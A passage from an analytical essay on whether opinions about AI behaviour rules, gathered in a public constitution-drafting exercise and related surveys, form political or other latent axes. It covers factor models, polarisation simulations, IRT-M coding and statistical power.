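| 1 | 0.3085 | 0.0687 | 0.2936 |
| 2 | 0.2899 | 0.0185 | 0.2784 |
| 3 | 0.2892 | 0.0008 | not completed |

There are two datasets because X publishes only its latest release, which shrank before the three-factor test was complete. The map of raters and notes comes from the larger June release.

The second factor's improvement is about a quarter of the first's. Andreou and Sirivianos repeated the comparison with five random choices of hidden ratings, and the improvement was always between 0.015 and 0.030. The third factor adds almost nothing (0.0008), and even that may be an overestimate, because the two-factor model was still improving when it reached its training limit.

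The factors look more equal in importance when judged by their shares of variance than by how much they reduce squared error. In the July data, the second of two factors had 46% of the variance but accounted for only 19% of the reduction in squared error. With three factors, the variance split 36%, 33% and 31%, which makes all three look almost equally important.

### Two axes in Community Notes

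A second factor could improve predictions without representing a viewpoint. It might only identify which notes are about a certain topic, or which notes people argue over. Andreou and Sirivianos tested this with the two topics furthest out on the second axis, which were COVID and vaccines, and Ukraine and Russia.

They removed both topics and estimated raters' positions from 45.9 million ratings of notes on eight other topics. They then kept those positions fixed, used half of the ratings on each removed topic to place its notes, and predicted the other half. As a check, they shuffled the second-axis positions among raters and repeated the test.

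| Removed topic | Error with intercepts only | With first axis | With both axes | Gain from second axis | Gain after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID and vaccines | 0.3835 | 0.3348 | 0.2705 | 0.064 | −0.007 |
| Ukraine and Russia | 0.3831 | 0.3517 | 0.2822 | 0.070 | −0.006 |

People's ratings of notes on topics like guns, climate and immigration helped predict how they would rate notes about vaccines. The axis can't just be a label for the vaccine topic, because the model placed the raters without using any vaccine notes. It also can't measure only how controversial a note is, because the task was to predict which raters would like each note.

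Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the first axis in the full data as left/right politics. Notes on immigration, elections and climate are spread widely along it, while notes on scams and cryptocurrency are closer to the middle. They interpret the second axis as trust in institutions, because the COVID and Ukraine notes at its far end often set official or scientific sources against sceptics. They also cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, who compared X's own single factor with outside measures in 13 countries and found that it aligned with left/right politics and partly with hostility to elites.

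The evidence that a second axis exists is stronger than the evidence that it represents trust. Andreou and Sirivianos had no direct measure of anyone's politics or trust in institutions. They also acknowledge that the axis found in the transfer test may not be the trust axis. It correlated weakly with both axes of the full map, with an absolute correlation of 0.26 in each case.

The second axis could also carry over from one topic to another for other reasons. Some raters may be more lenient than others, or the axis may partly reflect how extreme people are on the first. Among raters with at least 50 ratings, leniency and extremity together explained 9.6% of the variance in positions on the second axis. X's grouping of raters by region, country or language explained 7.1%, so part of the axis may be regional.

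A model with only one axis can make division along a second axis look like low support. Among notes that have at least 100 ratings and barely divide raters on the first axis, X published 71.5% of those nearest the middle of the second axis and 11.7% of those furthest out. A one-factor model gives the outlying notes low intercepts and cannot represent their strong support at one end of the second axis. Similarly, an AI rule could appeal equally to left and right but divide people by how much they trust official sources. A map with one political axis would show only that the rule was less popular.

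### How polarisation can hide dimensions

An analysis can also find too few dimensions. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, argue that two strongly divided parties can make opinions with many dimensions look one-dimensional. They tested this with 3,600 simulated legislatures in which they knew the true number of dimensions.

Each legislature had 101 members in two camps, with one to 20 independent dimensions of opinion. Within a camp, opinions on each dimension followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The camps' averages were up to seven units apart on one to four dimensions and equal on the rest. Members voted on 5,000 random proposals and tended to choose the nearer outcome. Aldrich and colleagues then drew 525 votes in which the losing side had more than 3% of the vote, and fitted NOMINATE to them.

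The measure of fit was the proportional reduction in error, which compares the number of votes the model predicts wrongly with the number of votes on the losing side. If a vote splits 60 to 40 and the model predicts 10 members' votes wrongly, the reduction is (40 − 10)/40 = 0.75.

When the camps had the same average opinions, the results suggested few dimensions only if there really were few. As the gap between the averages grew, the results increasingly suggested one dimension, whether the true number was one or 15. A gap of three units was enough to produce figures like those for the real Senate. The Senate of 1959–1960, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War, had a gap of about three or four.

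For example, suppose there are seven dimensions and the camps are four units apart on two of them. The variance along the line between the camps is 1 + 2 × (4/2)² = 9, compared with 1 in each of the six other directions. That line accounts for 60% of the total variance, up from 14% without the gap. The other six disagreements are as large as before, but they matter much less for predicting votes.

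Analysing each camp separately removes the gap, and in the simulations it gave a much better estimate of the number of dimensions. In the real Senate from 1945 to 2010, the number appears to have fallen when both parties are analysed together, but not when each is analysed separately. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that this method depends on what drives votes within a party. If everything except party loyalty were random, the extra dimensions within each party would be noise.

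The effect appeared among simulated legislators who, like the participants in the AI exercise, had no party leaders to follow. It needs only two groups with clearly different opinions, and a gap on one or two subjects can be enough. Polis voters may be divided in this way if they react to the partisan wording of some rules.

The broad agreement on most AI rules suggests that any gap between camps is much smaller than in Congress, which would make polarisation a less likely explanation for a one-dimensional result. Polis's opinion groups can't show how large the gap is, because k-means produces one even when there are no real camps. In the simulations, the gap is the distance between the camps' centres divided by the spread within each camp. Splitting a single bell curve in half gives a gap of 2.6 on this measure, close to the gap of 3 that produced misleading results.

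A second axis can be detected even when opinion is polarised. Active raters on Community Notes form two camps on the first axis, yet the held-out test found a second. That test used tens of millions of ratings, and a small table of votes may not be enough to reveal one.

### What 38 votes per person can reveal

The average participant in the AI exercise cast more votes than a typical respondent in the 2012 election study answered questions. But the AI votes were spread over ten times as many columns:

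| Data | Answers per person | Answers per column | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| American National Election Studies, 2012 | 25 | 1,850 | 52,000 |
| Questionnaire for candidates | 47 | 2,700 | 600,000 |
| AI exercise, after moderation | at most 38 | at most 139 | at most 38,000 |
| Community Notes, June 2026 | 199 | 91 | 213 million |

Most of the AI votes also provide little information about where people stand. Judging by the median polarization index and the share of passes, about 91% of the answers on a typical rule were "agree". On such rules, 38 votes place someone on an axis about as precisely as 12 votes on evenly split rules. If half of the rules concern one axis and half another, a participant near the middle has a margin of error of about ±1.2 on each, even if every rule's parameters are already known. That range covers more than three quarters of the participants.

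The rules' parameters are uncertain too. For a rule with 139 votes and 91% support, the estimated discrimination has a margin of error of about ±0.6, even if every voter's position on the axis is known. So a rule whose true discrimination is a modest 0.5 could easily look unrelated to the axis.

By a rough calculation, a held-out test would have to detect an accuracy gain of about 0.45 percentage points to reveal a second axis. A model with no axes would get about 91% of the answers right by always predicting "agree" on popular rules. The calculation assumes that the first axis makes a fifth of the remaining 9% predictable, or 1.8 points, as it did for the public in Marble and Tyler's surveys. It also assumes that the second axis adds a quarter as much as the first, as in Community Notes.

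If the analyst hides 10% of the votes once, adding the second axis would lead to about 17 more correct predictions. If the axis changes the predictions for 2% of the hidden votes, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 17 in either direction, so the test would be inconclusive. If the analyst instead runs ten rounds, hiding a different 10% each time, the gain rises to about 170 votes and the margin of error to only about 54.

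The full test could therefore detect an axis of that strength if the model could learn it from so few votes per statement, which is doubtful. Errors from the same participant also tend to be correlated, so the real margin of error is wider. Finding a second axis would be good evidence that one exists, but a weaker one could exist even if the test finds none.

The choice of score matters for popular rules. Suppose adding a second axis raises someone's predicted chance of rejecting a rule from 9% to 40%, and they do reject it. Both predictions are wrong when scored by accuracy, because "agree" is still the more likely answer. The logarithmic penalty used in logistic models falls from 2.4 to 0.9, so it can show improvements that accuracy misses. The analyst should also repeat the test after shuffling the votes on each rule among the voters, which keeps the rule's popularity but breaks any link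 with the voters' other opinions.

With few votes per person, the shape of the opinion map is even less certain than the number of axes. Andreou and Sirivianos used a coefficient that indicates two camps when it exceeds 0.555:

| Raters included | First axis | Second axis |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.378 | 0.198 |
| At least 20 ratings | 0.488 | 0.260 |
| At least 50 ratings | 0.597 | 0.360 |
| At least 100 ratings | 0.641 | 0.384 |

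The two political camps appear only among fairly active raters, because the model pulls people with few ratings towards the middle. On the second axis, raters seem to be spread continuously at every level of activity. If opinions on AI formed two camps, a map of people with 38 votes each might not show the gap between them.

### How the statements limit the axes

Even with complete votes, an axis can appear only if several statements are about the same disagreement. In *Issues and Dimensions*, Rovny and Marks (2016) make the broader argument that the structure researchers find in public opinion depends on which issues they ask about and how general those issues are.

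Suppose votes on any two rules about the same subject have a correlation of 0.3 and votes on rules about different subjects are uncorrelated. In a principal component analysis where each rule has a variance of 1, a subject with m rules produces an axis with a variance of 1 + 0.3(m − 1). Ten rules give 3.7 and three give 1.6. A subject with a single rule gives 1, so it can't be distinguished from random variation in the votes on that rule. Adding more rules on that subject could reveal an axis even if nobody's opinion had changed. The number of dimensions therefore depends on which rules people vote on as well as on their opinions.

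*Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner and colleagues, 2025) studied how much the choice of questions matters on Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates using 75 questions. Selecting a favourable subset of questions could increase a party's appearances in the recommendations by more than 261%. They also point out that adding the negation of a question doubles its weight. Smartvote measures distances between answers and doesn't estimate axes, but repeated questions would strengthen an axis in a similar way.

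In the AI exercise, the team merged some similar rules only after the vote. A subject that participants wrote many rules about could therefore influence the map more than one that mattered just as much to them but produced a single rule. Moderation could also weaken or remove an axis. If the moderators rejected every rule like "The AI should report illegal activity", the votes would contain little evidence of a disagreement over whether AI systems should police their users.

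Analysts can test how much an axis depends on one subject by adapting the transfer test from Community Notes. They would remove all the rules about free speech, for example, estimate people's positions from the other rules, and check whether those positions predict votes on free speech. An organiser who suspects that trust in institutions divides people would have to include, before the vote, several rules about when an AI should defer to doctors, scientists or government agencies. Some should favour deference and others oppose it, so that analysts can distinguish trust from a habit of agreeing.

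## Whether the axes follow party lines

An axis follows party lines if people's positions on it predict their party or ideology, recorded separately from the votes. The prediction must also hold for people or votes the analyst did not use to build it.

Without that second condition, a table with many columns can seem to predict anything. Suppose an analyst replaced the 275 columns of the AI exercise with random numbers and used all of them to predict the party of the 1,002 participants. An ordinary regression would appear to explain about 27% of the variation in party, but it would be useless for predicting a new participant's party. An axis gives each person a single number, so a chance fit is much less likely, as long as the analyst chooses the axis before looking at anyone's party.

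An axis can also be related to party without being mainly about party. The table assumes two parties of equal size whose supporters' positions follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Correlation between position and party | Share of the variation on the axis explained by party | People whose party the axis predicts correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 62% |
| 0.6 | 36% | 77% |
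| 0.9 | 81% | 98% |

About 1,000 participants are enough for this test, because the margin of error for the correlation would be about ±0.06 even though each person's position is uncertain. That uncertainty would make the correlation look weaker than it is. If an average participant's votes carry only as much information as 12 votes on evenly split rules, as estimated earlier for the AI exercise, a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as about 0.52.

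The analyst can also test the link between party and the axis by hiding some votes and predicting them with two models, one based on party and the other on the axis. Both models need an intercept for each statement and each voter. If party predicts the hidden votes as well as the axis does, the axis mostly reflects party. If the axis does much better, the main disagreement is about something other than party, even if the two are correlated.

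### Why wording is a weak guide

Analysts often name an axis by reading the statements at its two ends. Morucci, Foster and colleagues (2021) explain in *Measurement That Matches Theory* that this can go wrong because a scaling model finds the dimensions that best predict the votes, and these need not match any concept the analyst has in mind. For example, if party loyalty drives legislators' votes on both economic and social questions, the model may return one axis that mixes the two and a second with no clear meaning.

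The statements at the ends are also a small selection from a long list. Suppose two groups have identical opinions, with 80% support for every statement, and about 70 people from each group vote on each one. Across 275 statements, the largest gap between the groups would typically be about 20 percentage points by chance alone. Polis makes this problem worse because it forms the groups from the same votes that the analyst then compares.

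### How rotation can create or hide a party axis

With two axes, the analyst also has to choose how to rotate the map. Suppose people's caution about AI and their party affect their votes equally, and the two have a correlation of 0.5. Principal component analysis returns uncorrelated axes, so it can't return caution and party themselves. Its first axis would be the sum of the two, which has a correlation of 0.87 with each. An analyst who had measured only one of them would name the axis after that one.

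The analyst could instead rotate the map until one axis correlates with party as strongly as possible. If the original axes have correlations of 0.3 and 0.4 with party, some rotation produces one axis with a correlation of 0.5 and another with none. Every rotation fits the votes equally well and gives the same combined figure, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, so that figure is a fairer measure of how far the whole map reflects party. To avoid fitting the rotation to chance patterns, the analyst can choose it using half of the participants and measure the correlation in the other half.

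### Anchor questions and IRT-M

An organiser can fix the direction of an axis by adding anchor questions, whose political meaning is already known. Participants might vote on taxes, abortion and gun control as well as on AI rules. The analyst then sets the policy questions' discrimination on the second axis to zero, so that they define the first, and lets the AI rules depend on both. A rule's discrimination on the first axis shows how closely votes on it follow ordinary politics.

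A handful of anchor questions gives only a rough measure of a person's politics. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their positions on four political issues each, drawn at random from 20. Most gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers. This doesn't show that they lack a consistent ideology, because someone who takes the conservative side on 75% of issues would still give mixed answers to four random questions 68% of the time. Organisers should therefore also ask people directly for their party and ideology.

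Morucci and colleagues' method, IRT-M, needs no outside information about the voters. The analyst decides what each dimension means before fitting the model and codes every item on every dimension. A code of 1 means that people higher on the dimension are more likely to say yes, −1 means that they are less likely to, and 0 means that the dimension makes no difference. NA means that the analyst assumes nothing about the relationship. In the ideal point formula, these codes make the item's discrimination positive, negative, zero or free. If every code is NA, IRT-M becomes an ordinary model that infers the dimensions from the data.

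Morucci and colleagues demonstrated the method on a 2021 European survey, with separate dimensions for economic, cultural, religious and health threats and for support for immigration and the European Union. They split a question about the respondent's job situation, which had four possible answers, into four yes-or-no items. On the economic threat dimension, they coded the two "bad" answers as 1, the two "good" answers as −1, and a question about a common asylum system as 0.

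Seed statements from the AI exercise could be coded in the same way. The codes below are only one possible choice:

| Statement, shortened | Right-wing politics | Fewer limits on AI | Trust in official sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect free speech, even for harmful content | 1 | 1 | NA |
| Individual liberty over collective welfare | 1 | NA | 0 |
| Prioritise marginalised communities | −1 | 0 | 0 |
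| Never endorse conspiracy theories | NA | −1 | 1 |
| Do not act as if giving official professional advice | 0 | −1 | NA |
| Never give information without being very confident of it | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Obey the user | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike principal components, these dimensions may be correlated. If the estimates for right-wing politics and for fewer limits on AI had a correlation close to 1, the votes would not be enough to distinguish the two dimensions.

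In simulations, IRT-M recovered the true positions with less error than established methods, and it did about as well or better even when many of the codes were wrong. Morucci and colleagues also hand-coded votes from two US Congresses. Legislators' positions on the economic dimension broadly matched those from DW-NOMINATE, a later version of NOMINATE. The second dimension was usually strongly correlated with the first, which Morucci and colleagues take as a sign of partisan voting.

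IRT-M can't show by itself that an axis is partisan. An analyst who codes the rule on marginalised communities as left-wing will get a dimension labelled left to right, even if Democrats and Republicans support the rule equally. The method makes the analyst's assumptions explicit and consistent across exercises, but testing them requires knowing each respondent's party.

### The statements that divided the AI exercise

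Huang and colleagues chart the share of each opinion group that agreed with, disagreed with or passed on the five statements that best distinguish the two groups. They chose the statements by comparing how likely each group was to cast a particular vote. Anthropic's post has a similar chart, but its figures differ slightly from the final ones because it uses the raw data, before the team removed invalid participants and statements.

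The two statements that Huang and colleagues name as lacking consensus, on the common good and on individual liberty, resemble a familiar argument between left and right. But someone could reject both because they don't want a chatbot to make such trade-offs.

The rest of the seed list gives a wider view. None of the eight seeds that the team had tagged as potentially controversial appears among the 75 principles of the public constitution, although one principle on misinformation mentions conspiracy theories. Nine of the other 13 seeds do appear in some form. The 12 missing seeds apparently scored too low on group-aware consensus. About half of them sound partisan, and all could have lost support for other reasons:

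| Missing seed, shortened | Party reading | Another possible reason for low support |
|---|---|---|
| Common good over individual rights | Left | An AI should not override anyone's rights |
| Individual liberty over collective welfare | Right | One user's wishes should not endanger others |
| Prioritise marginalised communities | Left | An AI should treat all users alike |
| Correct historical injustices and systemic biases | Left | The wording is technical |
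| Respect non-Western perspectives | Left, less clearly | It is unclear what this requires |
| Protect free speech, even for harmful content | Right | Harmful content is dangerous |
| Support democracy | None obvious | An AI should stay out of politics |
| Never endorse conspiracy theories | None obvious | It is unclear who decides what counts as one |
| Balance both sides on political issues | None obvious | Some issues do not have two good sides |
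| Obey the user | None obvious | Users may ask for harmful things |
| Do not act as if giving official professional advice | None obvious | People want medical and legal help |
| Do not act as if it has a human identity | None obvious | Some people like a human-like chatbot |

A low score doesn't prove that the groups disagreed, since both may have disliked the statement. Huang and colleagues give the partisan-sounding statement "AI should not be trained with the principles of DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) as an example of low overall agreement, alongside "AI should not give advice", and not as one that split the groups. A statement can also mention politics without dividing people by party. A participant's rule that the AI should give balanced information reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum" reached the constitution, merged with two similar rules.

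The published averages do not rule out large differences between the groups. On a typical statement, about 84% of votes were "agree". If both groups agreed at that rate, group-aware consensus would be 0.71. If 94% of one group and 74% of the other agreed, it would be 0.70. The reported median is 0.70, which fits either case.

Huang and colleagues' test of the finished models doesn't show whether the axes follow party lines either. The models trained on the public and original constitutions both matched liberal Americans' survey answers better than conservatives', and this lean didn't measurably differ between them. The public model was 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, probably because it refused more often to give opinions. But the team had already dropped the rules that divided the groups, so even a strongly partisan vote could have produced a constitution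 with no party lean.

The participants' demographics are a poor substitute for their party. Suppose an analyst guessed each person's party from age, gender, income and geography, and the guesses had a correlation of 0.25 with their actual party. An axis with a correlation of 0.6 with party would then have a correlation of only 0.15 with the guesses, if demographics affected the axis only through party. With 1,002 people, the analyst could detect this correlation, but it could also arise if older people were more cautious about AI regardless of party. The team also did not match the sample to the public by party, so it might contain too many Democrats or too many Republicans.

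### An analysis that would answer the question

The published votes don't record party, so fitting a roll-call model to them would not be enough to show whether the axes follow party lines. PureSpectrum, the survey company, might be able to recontact some participants and ask for their party and ideology. If 300 replied, the margin of error for a correlation between position and party would be about ±0.11, small enough to tell a strong link from a weak one. But people's politics may have changed since 2023, and those who reply may differ from those who don't. A new vote on the same statements would avoid both problems, although opinions on the rules may have changed too.

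To test whether the main axis follows party lines, an analyst would first fit a one-dimensional logistic model with an intercept for each voter, without using party, and measure how well voters' positions predict their party. Next, they would remove every statement that sounds political, such as those on free speech, marginalised communities and liberty, and estimate positions again from the rest. If the new positions still predicted party, the link would extend to how people think an AI should behave in general. If they didn't, the original axis probably reflected familiar political arguments that the organisers had included in the statements.

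The analyst should also look for axes among Democrats and Republicans separately, because a wide gap between the parties can hide other disagreements. The analyst should then compare how often each party's supporters passed on each statement, since an axis can weaken or rotate when one party's supporters skip more often.

### Approval of AI answers on political issues

Stray and colleagues measured how people's political positions affect their approval of what an AI says. They recruited 7,434 US participants through Prolific, an online study platform; 45% were conservative, 15% moderate and 40% liberal. For each of 20 divisive issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers, they prepared ten questions, nearly all based on Reddit posts. The wording ranged from neutral to strongly for or against a policy.

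Each question had eight AI-written answers. Five were default answers from GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. Participants stated their own position on an issue, read one answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated it on seven scales. Each person did this for four issues, for a total of 29,736 evaluations.

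The table shows average agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). The columns group participants by the side they took on the issue, which is not always their party's side.

| Answer | People on the conservative side | People on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
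| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

People approved much more of answers that took their side, but both sides approved of the balanced answer almost equally. Participants rated answers rather than rules, but the results suggest how people might vote on rules. A rule that an AI should argue for conservative policies would probably have high discrimination on a political axis, while a rule that it should present both sides would have low discrimination. This would help explain why so many participants in the AI exercise accepted rules about balance.

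The agreement is weaker on some issues. On abortion, people on the conservative side gave the balanced answer 26% less approval than the answer that took their side. On moving police funding to social services, people on the liberal side gave the balanced answer 14% less. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote that school vouchers had no second side to consider. Someone with this view might still agree with a general rule that an AI should be balanced, because the rule doesn't mention vouchers.

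Age, sex, ethnicity, student status and employment had small and mostly insignificant relationships with approval. This is another reason to doubt that the demographic data from the AI exercise could stand in for political views.

Stray and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis of the positions on the 20 issues. The first component separated liberals from conservatives. The second accounted for almost as much variation, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty lay closer to it. They argue from this that not every controversy fits a single axis. The left-right axis is well supported, because it matched participants' own descriptions of their ideology and conservative positions on different issues were positively correlated. The second axis is less certain. Each person answered only four of the 20 questions, so four fifths of the data was missing. Noise can also produce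 two axes of nearly equal size, as the scrambled Community Notes ratings showed.

### Guidelines and preferences in people's own words

The three runs in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) recorded participants' party. Overall support for the finished guidelines on medical advice, vaccine information and wars was between 75% and 81%, and it was no lower than 70–75% in any demographic group compared, including supporters of each party. This shows that people can write rules that supporters of both parties accept, even on vaccines and wars, where one might expect a partisan split. But the process had selected and revised the guidelines to win support across groups, so opinions on the proposals dropped along the way could still have followed party lines.

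Other evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset for which 1,500 people in 75 countries described in a few sentences how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these descriptions by the values they mention. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and no other value in more than about a quarter. Two subjects divided people:

| Subject | Respondents who mentioned it | In favour | Mixed | Against |
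|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI that behaves like a human | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails on what AI can say or do | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

The last three columns are shares of those who mentioned the subject. People wrote whatever came to mind, so those who didn't mention it may still care about it. The coding was also partly subjective, and the two human coders agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

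Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked for links with traits including gender, education, region and experience with AI, but not with political views. Some comments were clearly political. Among people who wanted an unbiased AI, some complained of a "woke/liberal" viewpoint and others of a "white male eurocentric" one. Both complaints support a rule that an AI should be impartial, so a vote on that rule would not separate the two groups.

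Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, contacted 530 of the same people again two years later. A language model extracted pairs of opposites from their written instructions, such as warm and robotic, and a clustering method grouped these into six axes:

- short or expansive answers
- factual reliability
- politeness
- neutrality or taking sides
- strict or loose content restrictions
- human warmth

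These axes come from the content of what people wrote, unlike the latent dimensions of a vote table, which come from which opinions go together. The clustering method requires the researcher to set the number of clusters, so the six axes are not evidence that opinion has six dimensions. The neutrality axis records whether someone wants an AI to take sides, and a Democrat or a Republican could hold either view.

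### Regulation and jobs are separate subjects

Opinions on regulating AI or on its economic effects are weak evidence of how people want a chatbot to behave. Regulation also involves how much power government should have, and Democrats and Republicans could disagree about that while wanting a chatbot to behave the same way.

Fears about jobs may follow party lines less closely. In a survey by Anthropic, 64% of Americans were worried that AI would displace jobs, a concern Anthropic describes as "remarkably evenly distributed". But a Democrat and a Republican who are equally worried about their jobs could still vote differently on the free speech rule.

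### Other candidates for the main axis

Party is only one possible explanation for the division in the AI exercise. Another is that some people want an AI to be cautious and others want it to be open, whatever their politics. Three of the missing seeds with no obvious link to party are about an AI obeying the user, acting as a professional and acting like a human. In the PRISM descriptions, some opponents of guardrails used phrases such as "political correctness" and "free speech", which many Americans would associate with the right. But others objected because software had flagged their fiction. One was frustrated that a model refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent.

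The published votes don't include party affiliation, but they could still help show whether the axis reflects partisanship or caution. If it is partisan, people who support the free speech rule should also put liberty first and oppose giving priority to marginalised communities. If it is about caution, they should instead reject the rules on professional advice and on giving information only when confident. Few people voted on both statements in any given pair, so an analyst would have to combine many pairs, for example with the IRT-M codes above.

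Trust in institutions is another candidate, especially since it may explain the second axis in Community Notes. The AI exercise was poorly designed to detect it, because only the seed on conspiracy theories clearly raises the issue. A general rule about honesty can also hide it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that people who asked for truth meant different things. Some wanted expert consensus or reliable sources, while others wanted facts even if unpopular or politically incorrect. In a sample of 50 PRISM conversations, one user dismissed factually correct answers on COVID vaccines as propaganda. All these people might agree that "The AI should tell the truth", so their votes would not reveal the disagreement.

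Familiarity with AI seems a weaker explanation. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Kirk and colleagues' participants who used language models daily rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. Yet 92% said their instructions from 2023 still reflected their preferences. They saw their old answers before responding, which may have encouraged them to agree, and 47% made some edits. Still, if familiarity strongly shaped these preferences, such a large increase in use should have changed more of them. Familiarity probably mattered even less in the AI exercise, because the screening questions had removed people who knew little about generative AI.

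Before comparing these explanations, an analyst should rule out that the axis merely reflects how readily people agree.

On the evidence so far, party plausibly influenced responses to the most political statements in the AI exercise, but caution is about as plausible an explanation as party for the axis as a whole. The two may overlap.

### If AI becomes a party issue

The answer for 2023 may not hold for later votes. Stray and colleagues recount that in July 2025 the White House required "ideologically neutral" AI from all government contractors, and AI companies began adjusting their models to meet various tests of neutrality. They also found that default answers from four of the five models were more popular among liberals. If politicians make political bias in AI a campaign issue, people may start to judge rules for AI by which party supports them. A rule about correcting bias could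 then divide voters more sharply by party, even with the same wording.

Stray and colleagues note that in polarised societies, opinions on all issues begin to correlate. The stable preferences in PRISM-X suggest that opinions on AI need not follow this pattern quickly. But the PRISM-X participants came from 52 countries and mostly described general qualities such as honesty and politeness, which are harder to make partisan than free speech or diversity.

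Organisers could track the change by repeating a fixed set of statements every year or two and recording party each time. Even then, the meaning of an axis can shift. Morucci and colleagues give an example from Congress, where the second dimension was once linked to civil rights but later was not. An analyst who kept the civil rights label would have misread the later votes.
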